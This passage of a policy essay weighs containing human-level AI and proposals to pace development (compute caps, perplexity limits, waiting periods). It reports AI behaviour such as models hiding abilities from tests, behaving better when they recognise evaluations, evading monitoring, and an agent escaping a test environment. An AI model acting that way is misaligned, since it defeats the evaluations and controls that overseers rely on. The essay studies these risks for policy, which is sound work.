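0.1 × 0.335 ÷ (0.1 × 0.335 + 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

Further tests help very little. They can catch an ability that earlier tests missed by accident, but a system that is hiding the ability fails them all, so the chance that the system has it never falls below about 3.2%. Interpreting the tests therefore depends on the system's goals, which the argument from inability was supposed to make irrelevant.

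One remedy is to train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task well. If that copy fails, the original probably can't do the task either. A LessWrong commenter who suggested this for persuasion noted that the copy could still be failing on purpose.

A model's record in public use provides some reassurance. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. There is no such evidence for a model that a company uses only internally, such as Model 2.

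### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's published assessments show how much a developer can depend on its models being too weak to be dangerous. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low" that month. According to the post, the company also sounded less sure of its "low" rating for the risk from automated research, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

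Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its case on misalignment with several claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Several others are about goals, including the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. The rest are mostly about safeguards.

An argument for containment can't rely on Anthropic's claims about models' goals, and without them the company's case is much weaker. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Most of the remaining reassurance comes from its claim about models' abilities. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that abilities change suddenly as models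 grow.

METR's reviewers similarly attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

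The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it appeared without redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the publication process.

The review is encouraging about containing the models of July 2026, but it gives less reason to think that the sweet spot exists. If those models were safe mainly because they could not do enough, they may have been below the sweet spot, with too little judgement to transform safety research or to take over. The April experiment shows that they were useful, but Carlsmith's definition requires a radical improvement. The idea will be tested when a system's judgement is good enough to provide one and METR or someone else has to decide again whether the system is still too weak to be dangerous.

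An assessment based on what a model cannot do also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's report covered its models as of July 15, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on October 20. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown by about 85% between those dates.

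## Whether people would hold AI at this level

Containing a human-level AI does not stop people from building a stronger one. Its developer can openly train a successor, with or without its help, and competitors can train stronger systems of their own. The containment claim depends on people choosing to stop at human level, or at least to stay there long enough for the contained system's work to be useful.

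In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on the pace of AI development. Neither announced a plan to stop at human level, and few proposals set the limit there. Plans to cap computing power are usually meant to keep AI below that level, while OpenAI's proposal is about how far superintelligence may go beyond it.

### Stopping now or stopping at human level

People who would rather pause AI later than now give two main reasons. They think AI will not be catastrophically dangerous until it passes human level, and they want human-level AI to help with safety research. Carlsmith's case for pausing in the sweet spot relies on the second reason.

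Others want a pause as soon as possible and argue that stopping at human level would be harder. By then AI would be so valuable that investors and lobbyists would fight any pause. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes the prize as a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. But a pause at human level would let companies keep selling human-level AI, whereas a pause now would deny it to them. They would be tempted to continue by the extra profit from a still stronger system, which might be enormous but would be less certain than the profit they were already making.

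The argument about research is harder to answer. AI that can speed up safety work would probably speed up capabilities research even more, which would make a pause harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for a team of people with doctorates if AI research requires one, but they would have to look for the chips if one person with access to the latest model could do the same work.

Advocates of an early pause also doubt that a leading developer would judge well when to stop. Some people want the most careful company to stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety at the last minute. That company would then have to choose between a possible disaster if it continued and a certain loss of profit if it stopped. If it expected a rival to take the same risk a few months later, stopping would seem expensive and pointless. Finally, cheap AI labour that companies can copy without limit might change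 society so much that earlier plans no longer worked.

The main counterargument, which some advocates of an early pause accept, is that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it far more if it took people's jobs. That anger might create more political will for a pause than AI profits would create against one. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful development. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and scientific consensus that it was safe.

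But anger about jobs might lead to a different pause from the one the containment claim requires. Voters who had lost work to human-level AI would have more reason to ban its use than to ban training stronger AI. A government could satisfy them by restricting the AI that people had hoped would do safety research, while companies kept developing its successor in private.

### Caps on computing power

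Aguirre would ban AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He favours tools that lack at least one of the three. The human-level AI described in the containment claim would have the generality and the intelligence, so his proposal would allow it only if developers kept its autonomy low.

Aguirre mainly proposes two hard caps, one on the compute used to train a system and one on the compute used to run it. The training cap would limit how capable a system can become, and the running cap would limit how fast it can operate. Governments would write both caps into law, and chipmakers would build them into AI chips using security features like those in phones. Only a few companies make such chips, so enforcement could start with them. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three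 properties, and protect makers of more limited systems from that liability.

The running cap restricts the speed and number of AI copies, which the ceiling in premise 1 does not. By Nesov's estimates, one copy of the largest 2026 model needs about 3.4 × 10¹³ operations a second to think at human pace. Under an illustrative cap of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a system could run about 30 such copies, or one copy at 30 times human pace. A developer could get round this by running a thousand separate systems, each just under the cap, and letting them share files. The law would therefore have to define what counts as one system or limit a developer's total. It would also need to lower the cap regularly, since the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year. Locks on new chips would not restrict the chips that companies already own.

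Researchers at MIRI have drafted a stricter plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress, potentially for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. The agreement would set these limits:

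- It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- States would ban research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of that checking.

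The chip limit reinforces the training limits. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for ordinary use, 16 H100s would take a month to reach 10²² operations and about eight years to reach 10²⁴. But 1,000 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ in seven weeks, so the agreement depends on finding clusters of that size quickly.

Better training methods are a bigger threat to the limit on training compute, because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Nesov estimates the largest 2026 training run at 1,300 times the prohibited level. How soon a legal run could produce an equally capable model depends on how quickly the compute needed falls.

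| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations match the 2026 model |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.3 |
| Threefold | 6.5 |
| Tenfold | 3.1 |
| Fiftyfold | 1.8 |

Epoch AI's best guess for recent years is tenfold, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. The agreement should slow the fall, because it would ban much of the research and all of the large experiments. Scher and colleagues still expect some erosion, which is one reason they set the limits so low and restrict research as well as hardware. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could learn on one gaming card, only the agreement's research ban would apply to it.

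Further training of existing models is another gap. Fine-tuning Nesov's 2026 model on a billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, just under the level that requires approval. To close the gap, inspectors would have to count the operations from later training toward the original run's total or limit later training separately.

Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. They concede that the political will does not exist, and they list the plan's drawbacks as lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the end of the American lead. These drawbacks are easier to accept for someone who agrees with them that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable and that no milder measure would remove it.

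### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

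Unlike a cap on compute, a ban on traits does not weaken as training methods improve. But someone has to test for the traits, and a misaligned system might hide them. A list of banned traits broad enough to catch such a system early would probably also cover ordinary products, which is close to Reason's complaint.

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. If the law covered only AI that develops its successor fully autonomously, as Anthropic defines it, no company would have to change anything yet. If it covered any use of AI to help build better AI, as Forethought defines it, the law would forbid much of the daily work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

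### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal would limit how fast and how far AI advances beyond human level, not hold it at that level.

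Under the proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers must show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair about the text, which gives nobody the power to refuse to move a threshold, but too harsh about the principle, since a threshold that someone could refuse to move would be a real limit.

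OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. For each token in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text.

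Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8.

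Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. A better training method lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, and so stay under a compute cap, but the improvement still shows in the model's perplexity. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity for this reason.

A score of 0.76 measures how well a model predicts text, but not how the model compares with an expert at research or hacking. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A developer that wanted to stop at human level therefore could not choose the right score in advance, and would learn where that level was only after passing it.

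Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal score for overall ability.

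| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would also have allowed most of what OpenAI released until late 2025, including its reasoning models. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrict OpenAI much more now.

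Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their scores worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model built without the letter Z. It would score badly on any text containing a Z, but could do most work just as well.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Suppose the logarithms in the formula add up to −100 for a passage. If the developer's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.0. If it divides the passage into 125 shorter tokens, an equally good model scores 0.8. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but companies also test on different texts. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes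 Claude's Loss Curve*). The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that even the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text.

The third objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own training after the attack on Hugging Face. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's concern that developers could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Pachocki himself thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, so progress might jump when the limit rose.

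Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these difficulties, including progress outside pretraining and the problem of comparing companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed a simple version of his idea in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judged that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

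Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to what makes a system dangerous, but they are harder to measure, as METR's assessments of Anthropic have shown. Perplexity is a definite number, so a company that had promised to stay above 0.75 would find it harder to explain away a score of 0.72 than a disappointing judgement about its safeguards.

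### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Dario Amodei's proposal leaves developers free to train stronger models but delays their use in AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He outlines a law with five elements:

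1. risk assessments
2. testing and auditing
3. outside evaluators with access like that of employees
4. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
5. measures to pace the frontier of AI

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, each model would build its own successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. His speed limit is meant to draw a line between the two. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

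Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, and Amodei said it could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Olle Häggström was scathing about Amodei's second essay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading the second, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress would happen during the 14-day wait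 for each one. The waits would then add 84 days. He called both assumptions optimistic.

The same sum for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, but research would not stop during the waits. It would continue with the previous model. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, then the work that the old model helps people do in *w* days would take *w*/*k* days with the new one. The time lost is therefore

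*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If *k* is 2, each wait delays progress by half its length. If *k* is 1.2, a 14-day wait delays it by little more than two days. Gould and Bostock (2026) made a fuller calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They gave the same reason for the small delay, which is that the best AI already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

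| Length of wait | Six waits, with no progress during them | Six waits, if each model doubles the pace of research | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | Not given |

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei argued that delaying critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would provide about four months.

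*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones: full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates assume that developers apply the wait to every small improvement. Anthropic's delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime.

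All these models are uncertain, and adding up days misses the best argument for a waiting period, which is that it limits how often AI can help build its successor. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. If no model can help with research until 60 days after its training, a chain of models that each help build the next can have at most about six links a year. The limit would be about four links with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day one. This hardly matters while training a new generation takes months, but it would matter a great deal if AI could otherwise build a successor every week. However, a waiting period limits only the number of links, and a single new model might be a large enough advance to go well beyond human level.

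A developer could also evade the rule. It might release many small improvements and claim that none was "significantly" more capable. It might use unfinished versions of a model before the wait began, or classify work on capabilities as safety research. A law would have to settle each of these points, and the regulator would need to see what a company's models were doing every day. Amodei proposes evaluators with employee-like access, who could help with that.

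Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he sees some value in Anthropic practising the technique. Häggström objects on moral grounds that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever others do.

### How long one developer's restraint lasts

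A developer that pauses alone gains about as much time as its lead over the next developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before others caught up. If Anthropic paused alone, it would have much less time, since OpenAI's best model is close to its own.

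Rivals might take longer to overtake the leader than to catch up with it. A follower can catch up by copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs, but it has to find the next improvement itself. However, rivals with human-level AI would have plenty of help finding it.

Six months could still be valuable if AI did much of the safety research. If AI made that research five times as fast, six months would produce as much as two and a half years at the earlier pace. Whether this is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he is not confident that AI labour would shorten this to a year or two.

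Open models, which AISI found only four to eight months behind closed ones, make restraint even harder. Once a human-level model is public, its makers cannot withdraw it, and people could remove its safeguards or train it further. Even the strict chip limit in the halt agreement would leave room for large models, because it would allow 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and seven can hold the 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6. A halt would keep developers from publishing much stronger models, but it could not recall copies people already had.

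Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an AI agent got out of a test environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's announcement in November. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have concluded that 14 days would cost the company very little. A decision to stop at human level would test their patience far more.

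Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He accepts that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. A short waiting period might well spread in the way Amodei describes, because it would slow a company down only a little. But a company that stopped at human level would soon lose its lead, and with it much of the influence that his strategy depends on.

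Governments could in principle stop everyone at once. The companies have agreed to develop safety standards under a White House accord, and the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither step limits how capable AI may become. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. He opposes a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China's leaders were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

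Their disagreement about China is partly about how much time safety requires. If an extra year or two is enough, the American lead and export controls might provide much of that time without a treaty. If safety requires many years, one country cannot provide them by restraint alone, even if every American developer contains its human-level AI perfectly.
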